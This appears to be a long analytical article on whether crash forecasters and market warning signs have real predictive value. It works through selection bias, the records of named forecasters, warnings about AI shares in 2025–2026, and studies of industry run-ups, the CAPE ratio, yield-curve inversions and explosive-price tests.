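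Part of this failure comes from the way economists state their forecasts. Recessions occurred in about one country-year in ten, so the most likely outcome a year ahead is nearly always growth. An economist who puts the chance of a recession at 30%, three times the base rate, will still forecast growth, and the audit will record a miss if the recession comes. The missed recessions therefore show that growth forecasts are useless as warnings, but not that economists were unaware of the rising risk. Scoring published recession probabilities, with the Brier score or a similar measure, would be a fairer test of whether economists saw the risk rising.

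## Forecasters made famous by one call

Auditors of forecasting records include every forecaster, but the public mostly hears from those who were right about something dramatic. After a crash, reporters look for people who predicted it, and those people become famous regardless of the rest of their record.

### How a crash selects its forecasters

Suppose that 1,000 forecasters have no skill, and that each warns of a crash in one year out of ten, chosen at random. When a crash comes, about 100 will have warned of it that year. When a second comes, about ten will have called both. After a third, there is a 63% chance that at least one person has called all three. That person can produce three genuine, dated warnings, and few people will look up the person's other warnings.

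Real forecasters differ in how often they warn, which makes the selection worse. Suppose instead that 900 of the 1,000 warn in one year out of 20, while the other 100 are pessimists who warn every second year. About 45 of the 900 and 50 of the pessimists will call the first crash. About two of the 900 and 25 of the pessimists will also call the second. The pessimists are a tenth of all forecasters but more than 90% of those who called both crashes. People made famous by a crash will therefore tend to go on predicting crashes.

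Those who correctly call a crash include skilled forecasters as well as lucky ones. If ten of 1,000 forecasters could warn before 80% of crashes, while the rest warned at random one year in ten, skilled forecasters would make up about 7% of those who called one crash and 39% of those who called two. A second correct call therefore raises the probability that a forecaster is skilled by much more than the first, as long as the forecaster does not warn most of the time.

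Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated what happens when people judge forecasts only after extreme events. They drew 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve centred on zero. The first forecaster knew as much as anyone could about each outcome. The second always forecast zero. The third, the "extremist", knew as much as the first but always added 2.5 to the forecast.

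| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecaster performs by far the worst overall but the best in extreme cases. When forecasters are judged only on those cases, Lerch and colleagues write, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

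### The opposite-tips fraud

A swindler can produce a perfect record on purpose. *Scams and Cons* (Ransom, 2021) describes the "Baltimore stockbroker" fraud, in which the sender writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall. The sender then drops the 512 who got the wrong tip, splits the rest in half and repeats. After ten rounds and 2,046 messages, one person has received ten correct tips in a row. Stopping after five rounds would leave 32 people who had each received five correct tips in a row.

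In the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg's version of the scam, retold by Breaking Nasdaq, the request for money arrives on the eleventh day. The victim's reasoning is understandable, because ten correct guesses in a row would happen by luck only once in 1,024 attempts, and the victim cannot see that there were 1,024 attempts.

The 1,000 honest forecasters produce the same result without cheating, because the public forgets the ones who were wrong. The reward for seeming able to predict the market can be large in either case. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Sean David Morton, a self-proclaimed psychic, with fraudulently raising $6 million after telling investors he could predict market highs and lows (SEC (2010)).

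### Babson, Garzarelli and Prechter

Roger Babson, a newsletter writer, said in a speech on 5 September 1929 that "sooner or later a crash is coming". The Dow had peaked two days earlier. It fell on the day of the speech, lost nearly half its value by mid-November and was about a third lower a year after the speech. The forecast made Babson famous.

Babson had also warned of trouble in 1927 and 1928, according to the Wall Street Journal's *How to Get Rich and Famous From a Stock Market Crash* (2023), and later announced a recovery too early. The Dow rose 29% in 1927 and 48% in 1928. Someone who sold at the end of 1927, with the Dow at 202, could still have bought back slightly cheaper in November 1929 and for about a fifth of the price in July 1932. But his forecast of a crash "sooner or later" had no deadline, so it could hardly have failed.

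Elaine Garzarelli, a Wall Street strategist, predicted a collapse days before 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 lost 20% in a day. A year later the index was still about 10% below its level a week before the crash. A one-day fall of that size had no precedent, so a warning that close to it would be hard to make by luck. But thousands of people comment on the market every week, and she became known because her prediction turned out to be right.

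For a while Garzarelli was the best-paid strategist on Wall Street, and then ran mutual funds that performed poorly. She told the *Journal* that auditors had confirmed her website's claim of "94.5% correct calls". That figure means little without a list of the calls and the rule for scoring them.

Robert Prechter became famous for predicting a roaring bull market in 1982, after 16 poor years for shares. The S&P 500 gained 58% in the year after its low that August. Prechter uses Elliott Wave theory, which holds that crowd psychology moves prices in repeating wave patterns. He later predicted crashes that never came. He finished last of the 68 experts in CXO Advisory's audit, and Bailey and colleagues' reweighting gave him an accuracy of 17%, as Swedroe (2019) reports in *Measuring Value In Forecasts*. Prechter told the *Journal* that criticisms of his record were "about right".

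### Roubini and the housing bust

Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, has the strongest claim among these forecasters to have understood what was wrong. He also made forecasts specific enough to check.

| When | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late summer 2006 | US recession to begin in November or December 2006, S&P 500 to fall 15% to 20% by June 2007 | Recession began in December 2007, and the index rose about 15% by the end of June |
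| 7 September 2006 | Recession "by next year", with very high likelihood | Recession began in December 2007 |
| September 2007 | Hard landing in full swing by the beginning of 2008 | Recession began in December 2007 |
| October 2008 | Hundreds of hedge funds to fail, governments to close markets for a week or two | Markets stayed open |
| January 2009 | Oil below $40 throughout 2009 | Just under $80 at the end of the year |
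| March 2009 | S&P 500 below 600 that year | Lowest close 677, year-end close 1,115 |

The first forecast comes from The New York Sun's *Frightening Talk of a Monster Recession*. The second comes from the International Monetary Fund speech that made Roubini famous, as quoted in The Unassuming Economist's *The Return of Dr. Doom*. The third comes from Roubini's own look back in 2007, reposted in Wenxuecity's *Revisiting Predictions Made a Year Ago*. Keohane (2011) collected the last three in *That guy who called the big one?*

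The first two forecasts were made within a couple of weeks of each other and describe the same recession, but one was wrong by a year and the other was right with a month to spare. People remember the vaguer one. The difference in timing is clearer in share prices. The S&P 500 rose about 12% in the year after the IMF speech, then fell 57% between October 2007 and March 2009.

Roubini predicted what would happen more accurately than when. By his own account in The Open University's *Prof Nouriel Roubini, Stern School of Business (2009)*, he argued in 2006 that builders were producing more homes than even speculators wanted, and he expected home prices to fall at least 20%. They fell roughly 27% nationally between 2006 and 2012. Mihm (2008) writes in *Dr. Doom*, a *New York Times* profile, that Roubini's 2006 speech traced a chain from mortgage defaults through mortgage-backed securities to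 the global financial system. Events followed roughly that order. A forecast with several linked steps is much harder to get right by luck than a forecast that something bad will happen.

The reasons Roubini gave The New York Sun for his forecast were not all equally good. Besides housing, he listed oil at $70 a barrel, rising interest rates, falling real wages and household debt. He also expected the US economy to shrink by 2% in 2007, but it grew by about 2%.

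Someone who sold shares on the day of Roubini's speech missed a rise of about 12% over the next year, but by March 2009 the index was 48% below the selling price. Anyone who then stayed out because of his forecast that the index would fall to 600 missed a 65% rise from the low by the end of the year. Roubini's diagnosis of the housing market did not help him recognise the stock market's low. His website features his successes under the heading "What Nouriel got right".

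### Hussman and Faber

John Hussman, a mutual fund manager, warned somewhat early of the crashes that began in 2000 and 2007, according to Business Insider's *People Who Predict Stock-Market Crashes In Bull Markets Always Look Like Idiots*. He stayed cautious at the bottom in 2009, missed the recovery and underperformed badly for five years.

In 2014, with the S&P 500 near 2,000, Hussman again warned of a crash. Business Insider wrote that he would deserve some derision if the index rose to 3,000 over the next several years, and would look like a genius if it crashed. A year later the index was 2% or 3% lower, and it fell to a low of 1,829 in February 2016, about 9% below 2,000. It passed 3,000 in July 2019. Even at the low of the 2020 crash it was 12% higher than when he warned, so readers who sold then never had the chance to buy back at a much lower price.

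In Hussman's favour, he published detailed analysis based on share valuations and used it to manage real money. High valuations tend to come before poor returns over a decade or more, but they are a poor guide to the next year or two. Hussman has similarly noted that people who successfully predict crashes rarely get the timing right.

His trouble getting back into the market is typical. Mark Hulbert, quoted in The Reformed Broker's *The guys who get you out will never get you back in*, found that only 11 of 81 market timers made money in the bear market of 2000 to 2002. Those 11 then lost all their profits and more by failing to get back in. From March 2000 to 2014, they lost an average of 0.8% a year, while a fund holding the whole US market gained 4.2% a year.

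Marc Faber, who publishes the *Gloom, Boom & Doom Report*, is famous largely because he warned clients before the 1987 crash. Swedroe's *'Gurus' Without A Clue* (2015) collects Faber's later warnings, partly from research by the investment manager Barry Ritholtz.

| Faber's warning | S&P 500 afterwards |
|---|---|
| September 2009: stocks have probably peaked | Up 8% in a year |
| 2011: the bear market has begun | Fell 19.4% from April to October, ended the year unchanged |
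| 2012: a crash like 1987 this year | Up 13% in 2012 |
| 25 June 2013: a 30% drop | Up 23% in a year |
| 19 December 2013: further decline from November's high | Up 14% by the end of 2014 |
| 30 April 2015: a fall of at least 30% or 40% | Down 1% in a year, 12% at the lowest point |

Faber repeated his warning of a 1987-style crash in 2013 and 2014. After his 2011 call, the market came within a point of the usual definition of a bear market, so he had one success in six if that call is generously counted and none otherwise. In June 2013 he also recommended gold, which fell about 2% by the end of that year. Swedroe notes that the market loses money in about 30% of years, so a forecaster who predicts a loss every year will be right about that often.

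### Burry after the big short

Michael Burry is the only forecaster here whose famous call was mainly a bet. In 2005, after he had studied the loans, his investment firm, Scion, began buying insurance against defaults on risky US mortgages. The insurance cost money every month while house prices held up, then made large profits in 2007 and 2008. This is good evidence that he understood the mortgages, because he had a specific argument, risked a lot on it, and kept the position for about two years while it was losing money.

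The *Journal* listed five public warnings that Burry made between 2019 and 2023 and calculated that the S&P 500 rose in the six months after each, at an average annualised rate of 34%. His record looks slightly better over a longer window. The table uses closing prices without dividends.

| Burry's warning | Six months later | One year later | Lowest close within the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2019, a bubble in passive investing | +2% | +21% | −23% |
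| 13 March 2020, a large bearish bet | +23% | +45% | −17% |
| 16 June 2021, the greatest speculative bubble | +11% | −13% | −13% |
| 29 September 2022, possibly worse than 2008 | +11% | +18% | −2% |
| 31 January 2023, "SELL" | +13% | +19% | −5% |

The six-month window for the first warning closed on 28 February 2020, when the index had dropped 13% from its record and was about to lose another 24%. A pandemic set off that crash, so it is weak evidence about passive investing. The June 2021 warning is the best of the five. Most speculative shares collapsed over the following year and the index went into a bear market in 2022, although it rose for six months first. The last two warnings were wrong. One came within two weeks of the 2022 low and the other three months into the recovery.

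In August 2023 Scion disclosed put options on two stock index funds. The *Journal* pointed out that Scion had not staked nearly everything on a crash, since options cost only a fraction of the value of the shares they cover. The bet looked that large because filings list options at notional value, the full value of those shares.

### Denrell and Fang's test

These cases are a biased sample because the forecasters were chosen for their fame. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) looked for the same pattern in a group not selected for fame. They used the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005, which asked for forecasts of variables such as interest rates and inflation. They called a forecast extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast.

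The economists who were best at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The economist who called the largest number of extreme outcomes correctly, six, missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Sung Won Sohn also came first in the survey for 2005 after placing 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds. He had raised his inflation forecast after visiting a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans.

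Forecasters who overreact to what they see make more extreme forecasts, and so get more of the extreme outcomes right (NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*). Denrell and Fang derived this from a formal model and also found it in two laboratory experiments.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasters see the same hint, which is the true outcome plus random noise with the same standard deviation. The careful forecaster predicts half the hint, which is the best forecast because half of the hint's variance is noise. The overreacting forecaster predicts the full hint. Outcomes and forecasts above 2 count as extreme.

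| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Extreme outcomes called | 6% | 63% |
| Extreme forecasts that prove wrong | 40% | 82% |

The overreacting forecaster predicts ten times as many extreme outcomes as one who does not overreact to the same information, but has twice the squared error. Reporters will find the overreacting forecaster after a disaster.

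An investor who fears crashes more than ordinary errors may prefer the overreacting forecaster, who catches 63% of crashes. An extreme outcome follows 18% of this forecaster's warnings, about eight times the base rate of 2.3%. But the careful forecaster could give the same information honestly by saying there is an 18% chance of an extreme outcome.

Denrell and Fang had too little data to fully support their conclusion. Daily Speculations, a trading website, objected that they used only three years of data. It also reported a correlation of 0.53 between forecasters' share of accurate extreme calls and their average error, and thought that Denrell and Fang's measure of extreme calls would produce such a link by chance. The second objection is partly right, because bold forecasters almost automatically make larger errors unless they are very good at choosing when to be bold. But the result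 does show that these economists were not that good at choosing. The short period matters more, because a few surprises in inflation or interest rates between 2002 and 2005 could have decided who looked accurate.

Bold forecasts may also come from incentives rather than poor judgement. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), who studied the same panel in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, cite work suggesting that forecasters may have incentives to be more extreme than accuracy requires. An economist may publish a forecast knowing it is unlikely to be right, since a correct one brings attention and a wrong one is soon forgotten. In either case, an investor can learn little from one bold success.

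### Warnings about AI shares, 2025–2026

In November 2025 Burry warned of a bubble in the shares of companies building or supplying AI (Rogelberg (2025), in *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry follows up cryptic AI bubble warning*). Quartz reported that Scion's filings showed put options on about $187 million of shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and $912 million in the software company Palantir. The two positions had cost roughly $10 million each, according to Parameter, together about 2% of the billion-dollar bet described in headlines.

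The real stake is also weaker evidence of Burry's beliefs than the headline suggests. If an option would pay 20 times its cost in a collapse, buying it makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance of a collapse is above 5%. The purchase shows that the buyer thinks the market is underestimating the risk, not that they expect a collapse.

Burry gave reasons that others could check. He argued that companies such as Meta and Oracle were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over five or six years, when he thought three was realistic (Roytburg, *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, 2025). He also compared Nvidia with Cisco, a network equipment maker that was a star of the dot-com boom and then lost about 90% of its value (Fortune, *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*, 2025).

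Nvidia cost about $200 a share when Burry's bets became public (3DTested). It fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026 (Bomey (2026), *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). On 20 November it fell 14% from a previous close of $145.98 (Xplisset (2026), *Did the AI Bubble Just Pop?*) to about $125, which implies a peak near $240 in October. Someone who sold on Burry's warning therefore missed a further rise of about 20%, but by 20 November had about 60% more money than someone who had kept the shares.

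The table scores the warnings of named forecasters as of 4 December 2026. The S&P 500 closed that day at 7,301.65 (24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026)), about 7% below its October high.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Outcome so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burry, November 2025 | Nvidia is overpriced | About $200, then about $125 on 20 November 2026 | Fulfilled, after a year |
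| Burry, November 2025 | Palantir is overpriced | About $185, then $175 in August 2026 | Open |
| Burry, November 2025 | AI bubble, read as a warning about the whole market | S&P 500 about 8% higher | Failed over the first year |
| Burry, November 2025 | Nvidia is another Cisco | Fell 47.5%, Cisco lost about 90% | Open |
| Burry, August 2026 | The market's calm is a sign of trouble | S&P 500 fell 11.6% from 6 October to 20 November | Fulfilled, if a correction counts |
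| David Trainer, November 2026 | AI bubble is popping, with much further to fall | Partial recovery since | Open, with no deadline |
| Anna Wong, November 2026 | Falling AI prices signal the end of the AI trade | Partial recovery since | Open, with no deadline |
| Luke Lango, December 2026 | Sellers are running out, so the worst is over | S&P 500 fell 1.4% on 4 December but is above its November low | Open, with no deadline |

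Bloomberg economist Wong pointed to a 50% drop in the price of using Anthropic's models (24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Loses $900 Billion in Seven Sessions as Bear Case Builds* (2026)). Newsletter editor Lango made the opposite call on 1 December, as AI shares recovered (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026)).

Burry's August 2026 warning came with the most precise commitments. He shorted Oracle at $144.63 and Palantir at $175, and added Nvidia puts expiring in December 2026 and June 2027 with strike prices in the low $100s (SentiSense's *Michael Burry Warns Market Calm May Signal Trouble Ahead*). Nvidia was still trading above those strikes on 20 November. He could already have sold the puts at a profit, since they gain value as the share price falls towards the strike, but the December ones will expire worthless on 18 December unless Nvidia falls below their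 strike price.

The fall in Nvidia does not settle whether Burry was right about the chips. Commentators on 20 November blamed hidden borrowing by investors, falling AI prices and a short seller's report on the chipmaker AMD, not depreciation. Falling AI prices could shorten the useful life of chips, which would support his argument indirectly. A direct test would be whether Meta, Oracle and others write down chips they still carry on their books at high values, which could happen years after the shares recover, or never.

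## Warning signs tested on every boom, including those that did not crash

Lists of people famous for predicting crashes include the warnings that preceded crashes, but testing a warning sign also requires the cases where it appeared and no crash followed. Several studies therefore define a boom by a fixed rule, apply the rule to decades of prices, and follow every boom that meets it.

### Forty industry booms

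Eugene Fama, an economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize, defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He argues that nobody has found a way to predict the decline. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this on US industries from 1926 to 2014, with two definitions:

- A run-up is a return of at least 100% over two years, both in absolute terms and in excess of the whole market. The industry must also have gained at least 50% over five years, which excludes rebounds from a collapse.
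- A crash is a fall of 40% or more that begins at any point in the two years after the run-up first meets the definition.

Only the first month that meets the definition counts, and the same industry can't have another run-up for two years. Under this rule, there were 40 run-ups; 21 crashed and 19 did not. Industries crashed in 14% of all two-year periods, so a crash was nearly four times as likely after a run-up.

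The next table shows how the odds change with the size of the run-up. The foreign figures come from the same test on industry sectors outside the US between 1987 and 2012.

| Minimum run-up | US run-ups | Crashed within two years | Gained a further 40% over two years | Foreign run-ups | Crashed within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | 153 | 42% |
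| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | 51 | 67% |

The foreign base rate was 24%, so the odds of a crash rise less sharply abroad, but they rise at every step. The US figure of 80% comes from 12 crashes in 15 run-ups. Even if those 15 run-ups were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%.

The 21 crashes are not independent, since they fall into about eight market episodes when grouped by date. Automobiles, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all boomed in 1928 and 1929, and five of the crashes followed run-ups in 1999 and 2000. Greenwood and colleagues adjusted their significance tests for run-ups in the same calendar year, but the adjustment doesn't increase the number of episodes.

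Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. After a run-up of 100%, the average industry gained 7% in the next year and lost that gain in the second. The industries that crashed lost 42% over the two years, while the others gained 46%. Health care stocks doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for the next three years.

Seventeen of the 21 industries that crashed kept rising after their run-up met the definition. On average the peak came six months later and 30% higher. Precious metals shares, flagged in December 1979, rose another 108% before they crashed.

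Greenwood and colleagues also looked for features that separate run-ups that crashed from those that did not. The ones that crashed tended to have rising volatility, more companies issuing new shares, faster gains towards the end, and larger gains among young firms than old ones. High trading volume accompanied both kinds, so it didn't help to tell them apart. With 40 cases and many candidate features, some would look useful by luck. At least five still predicted returns after a correction for the number of features tested, and volatility and share issuance also worked abroad.

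### Why market doublings look safer

Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, counted booms in whole national markets and found much less reason for alarm. He used yearly returns for 41 markets between 1900 and 2014, mostly adjusted for inflation or measured in dollars, and included markets that wars and revolutions had closed. A market doubled within a calendar year 72 times. In the following year, six of these markets doubled again and three halved (Argentina in 1977, Austria in 1924 and Poland in 1994).

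| After the boom | One-year doublings (72) | Three-year doublings (460) | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved in the next year | 4.2% | 4.6% | 2.2–2.3% |
| At half or less after five years | 15.3% | 10.4% | 6.3% |
| At double or more after five years | 26.4% | 21.7% | about 26% |

Goetzmann writes that a boom only slightly raises the probability of a crash. A market that doubles in one year is more than twice as likely as usual to halve over the next five years, but the usual chance is small. Five in six of the markets that doubled did not end the five years at half their boom level.

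Much of the difference between 53% and 4% comes from the definition of a crash. Greenwood and colleagues look for a fall from the highest point reached, while Goetzmann compares the price at the end of the boom with the price on a fixed later date. These measures can give very different results. The precious metals shares, for example, fell 48% from their peak but were still 9% above their starting price two years after the flag.

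Scoring the 40 industry run-ups by Goetzmann's method removes most of the disagreement. After one year, two of the 40 (5%) had lost half their value, close to the 4% he found for national markets. After two years, eight had (20%).

The same exercise works in reverse on Goetzmann's list, which gives every market's level for five years after its doubling.

| Rule applied to the 72 markets that doubled in a year | Markets | Share |
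|---|---|---|
| At half the boom level or less after exactly five years | 11 | 15% |
| At half the boom level or less at any of the five year-ends | 18 | 25% |
| Fell by half from any year-end high during the five years | 28 | 39% |

The second and third rules have no base rate, so they can't show how much a boom raises the chance of a severe fall. They do show that this chance was much higher than the first row suggests.

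The two samples also contain different kinds of boom. Seven of Goetzmann's 72 doublings were in 1933, when markets were recovering from the Depression, and Greenwood and colleagues would have excluded many such recoveries. Five more were in European markets in 1985. The dollar fell steeply in both years, which inflated returns measured in dollars.

### Extending the count to 1792 and 2024

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) repeated the industry test on more data in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*. With nearly the same definition of a run-up, they found 48 between 1926 and 2024. They found another 52 between 1871 and 1938 in industry indexes compiled by Alfred Cowles. On average, prices were flat after a run-up in both samples, matching the result of Greenwood and colleagues.

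The studies differ on whether booms lead to further booms. Goetzmann and colleagues found that after an industry doubled in 12 months, both another large gain and a crash became more likely. They concluded that a boom mainly identifies volatile industries. Greenwood and colleagues had already compared industries with equal past volatility and found that a run-up still greatly raised the chance of a crash. They also found that the chance of a further boom did not rise with the size of the run-up. The newer study by Goetzmann and colleagues uses shorter periods and does not repeat the volatility check, so it does not overturn the earlier result.

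Goetzmann and colleagues also counted booms in an index of large US companies since 1792. In 394 months, the index was up at least 50% over the previous three years. Within five years, 144 of those months were followed by another 50% gain and 50 by a full reversal, in which the index lost everything it had gained in the boom. The index had doubled over three years in only 65 months, of which seven were followed by another doubling and ten by a full reversal.

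The paper's discussion states that further booms outnumbered full reversals at every threshold, but its own counts for doublings are seven further booms and ten full reversals. Both counts are weak evidence because they may come from one or two historical events. As the paper points out, neighbouring months share almost all of their three-year window.

Some studies of bubbles leave out booms that did not crash. Firstlinks' *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon* describes a study by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood of US shares since 1980 that more than doubled within six months and then lost at least half their value. About a quarter of these shares took over a year to fall by half from their peak. According to the abstract quoted in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025), the media rarely used the word "bubble", and crash risk was highest after the most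 optimistic analyst forecasts. The study is useful evidence about how crashes unfold, but it can't support the Firstlinks headline. Every share in the sample crashed, so we can't use it to estimate how often talk of a bubble precedes a crash.

### The Shiller ratio

Robert Shiller, who shared the Nobel prize with Fama, calculates the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) by dividing the level of the S&P 500 by its companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. Averaging over ten years smooths out booms and recessions, when one year's profits can make shares look misleadingly cheap or expensive.

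Shiller and John Campbell had found that high ratios tended to come before poor returns over the next decade. In December 1996, when the ratio was about 28, Shiller took this warning to the US Federal Reserve. Project Syndicate's *Semi Rational Exuberance* reports his forecast that, after inflation, the S&P 500 would lose value in the decade to January 2006 and investors would earn about zero even with dividends.

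This forecast failed. The S&P 500 rose from about 614 in January 1996 to about 1,279 in January 2006, a gain of roughly 60% after inflation. It was near 748 when Shiller spoke to the Fed and peaked at 1,527 more than three years later, in March 2000. At its October 2002 low of 777, it was still above its level at the time of the warning, and it fell below that level only for a few weeks in early 2009.

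Someone who sold in December 1996 did better than these prices suggest, because cash earned interest. By October 2002, Treasury bills had returned about 29% and shares, including dividends, about 13%. The warning was useful to an investor who could stay out of the market while it doubled.

The ratio's later record is mixed.

| Start | Shiller ratio | Change in the S&P 500 over ten years, before inflation and dividends |
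|---|---|---|
| End of 1981 | about 8 | +240% |
| End of 1996 | about 28 | +91% |
| End of 1999 | 44 | −24% |
| End of 2006 | about 27 | +58% |
| End of 2016 | about 28 | +226% by 4 December 2026 |

High returns followed the very low cyclically adjusted price-earnings (CAPE) ratio of 1981, and low returns followed the record ratio of 1999, as the theory predicts. But the ratio was almost the same at the end of 1996, 2006 and 2016, and the S&P 500 then rose by 91%, 58% and 226%. Dimensional, a fund manager, compares the ratio at the end of each decade with returns over the next ten years, and advises investors to ignore bearish predictions based only on the ratio. One observation per decade is too few to prove or disprove the relationship.

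The ratio is much worse at signaling turning points. Bear markets have started with it at about 10, in November 1980, and about 43, in March 2000. It was about 18 when the 1987 crash began, almost exactly its median since 1925, which Fisher Investments puts at 17.82. That firm, whose founder Ken Fisher came second in CXO Advisory's older audit, correctly stresses that the ratio was never meant to forecast peaks and troughs, although many commentators use it that way.

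The ratio has been above 30 for most of the time since 2017, while the S&P 500 nearly tripled. There were bear markets in 2020 and 2022, but the signal was on nearly all the time, so those declines are weak evidence that it can predict bear markets.

The Shiller CAPE ratio reached 40.3 in 2026, its highest since late 1999 (Leger 2026, *Shiller CAPE Ratio*). Leger thinks valuations are little help in predicting the market over the next one to five years. His model, which uses the ratio, predicts that the S&P 500 will return 1.3% a year over the next 16 years. That estimate is less precise than its decimal place implies, because the ratio's history begins in 1881 and contains only nine separate 16-year periods.

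Shiller is more cautious than many who cite him. *Shiller Quarterly Market Forecast 4Q2025* (2025) uses a ratio of 39.5 to forecast a return of 1.5% a year before inflation, with a 95% range from −7.7% to 10.7%. At those rates, $100 would become about $116 after ten years, with a range from $45 to $276. In *Quarterly Review and Outlook*, published early in 2026, Shiller and Black saw some characteristics of a speculative bubble and wrote that high valuations could persist that year. Because they gave no date for a fall, unlike some of those who warned about AI shares, the correction of October and November 2026 neither confirms nor contradicts them.

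### The yield curve

The yield curve compares interest rates on loans of different lengths. Ten-year US government bonds usually pay more than three-month Treasury bills. The curve inverts when the short-term rate is higher, which tends to happen when the Federal Reserve has raised rates sharply and investors expect it to cut them later. Campbell Harvey, one of the two economists who audited the newsletters, linked the curve to later economic growth in his 1986 doctoral thesis.

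The table lists every inversion since 1966, based on monthly average rates, with the nearest large fall in the S&P 500. It omits isolated months in 2025 when the difference was near zero.

| Inversion began | Recession began | Nearest S&P 500 peak | Fall from that peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1966 | None | February 1966 | 22% |
| December 1968 | December 1969 | November 1968 | 36% |
| June 1973 | November 1973 | January 1973 | 48% |
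| November 1978 | January 1980 | February 1980 | 17% |
| October 1980 | July 1981 | November 1980 | 27% |
| June 1989 | July 1990 | July 1990 | 20% |
| July 2000 | March 2001 | March 2000 | 49% |
| August 2006 | December 2007 | October 2007 | 57% |
| June 2019 | February 2020 | February 2020 | 34% |
| November 2022 | None | January 2022 | 25% |

Yield-curve inversions have an excellent record as a recession signal. All eight recessions followed an inversion within a year and a half, and eight of the ten inversions preceded a recession. By comparison, economists' published growth forecasts made a year ahead missed nearly every recession. The 2020 recession makes the inversion record look better than it is, since nobody thinks bond investors foresaw the pandemic.

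The record is far weaker for stock market peaks. In five of the ten cases, the market had already peaked when the curve inverted. Selling at the inversion was still worthwhile in 1968, 1973 and 2000, because the S&P 500 fell at least another 30%. In 1966 the inversion came about a month before the market's low, and in November 2022 it came a month after. These were the only two inversions not followed by a recession, so both false alarms came near market lows, a bad time to sell.

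The Federal Reserve Bank of New York turns the curve into a monthly probability of recession 12 months ahead:

$$P=\Phi(-0.533-0.633\,s)$$

Here $s$ is the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate, in percentage points, and $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations on the bell curve into a probability. The probability of recession a year later is 7% when the ten-year rate is 1.5 points above the three-month rate, and 30% when the two are equal. In May 2023 the gap was −1.71 points, which gave a 71% probability of recession in May 2024, the highest since the early 1980s.

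The US economy did not fall into recession after the yield curve inverted. It grew by nearly 3% in both 2023 and 2024, and the curve returned to normal in December 2024. The S&P 500 rose about 48% in the two years after November 2022. Its next large fall, of 19%, began in February 2025, more than two years after the inversion.

A 71% forecast should fail nearly three times in ten, so one failure does not discredit it, though it does weaken the popular belief that an inversion guarantees a recession. Inflation, which had reached 9% in June 2022, is a plausible explanation for the failure. Investors could expect rate cuts because they expected inflation to fall, without expecting a recession. Some economists made that argument in 2022, but they could have been wrong.

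### Tests for explosive prices

Statisticians have tried to detect bubbles from the way prices grow. A price that follows a random walk is as likely to speed up as to slow down, while an explosive price grows faster the higher it gets. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the best-known test in 2015. In its simplest form it fits the equation

$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\alpha+\beta\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

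where $y_t$ is usually the ratio of share prices to dividends in month $t$, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. If $\beta$ is zero the series is a random walk, and if $\beta$ is positive it is explosive. Each month the test fits the equation to many stretches of data that end in that month but start at different times, and keeps the strongest evidence for a positive $\beta$. A bubble begins when this evidence passes a threshold that random walks rarely reach, and ends when it drops below the threshold.

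Unlike the log-periodic model, the test does not predict when a boom will end. It uses only data up to the month in question, so someone could have run it at the time. Phillips, Shi and Yu applied it to the US market from 1871 to 2010, and it identified the dot-com boom and the booms before the crashes of 1929 and 1987.

The test can signal a bubble years before prices peak, which makes it hard to use to avoid a crash. It dates the start of the dot-com bubble to late 1995, when the S&P 500 was near 600. The index then rose for more than four years to 1,527, and its 2002 low was still about 30% above its level at the first signal. The test also flagged a boom in 1955. The market fell by about a fifth in 1956 and 1957 but stayed above its price at the start of the signal.

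The dates can also be wrong. Purdue University's *From Booms to Busts* explains that the usual methods give the moment of collapse too much weight, which makes the estimated dates too late. Mohitosh Kejriwal and his co-authors limit this weight, and their dates were more accurate in simulations. Their correction applies to a collapse already in the data, so it seems more useful to historians than to someone deciding whether to sell.

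Detecting a bubble may be a reason to buy. CXO Advisory summarises a study by Guenster, Kole and Jacobsen, who looked for US industries whose prices suddenly accelerated beyond what standard models could explain. From 1926 to 2006, holding every industry in such a phase, and cash when there were none, earned 3% to 8% a year more than those models predicted. The gains before the crashes were larger than the losses during them. These figures come from a backtest and vary with the model used to define a normal return.

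### A raised probability and a date

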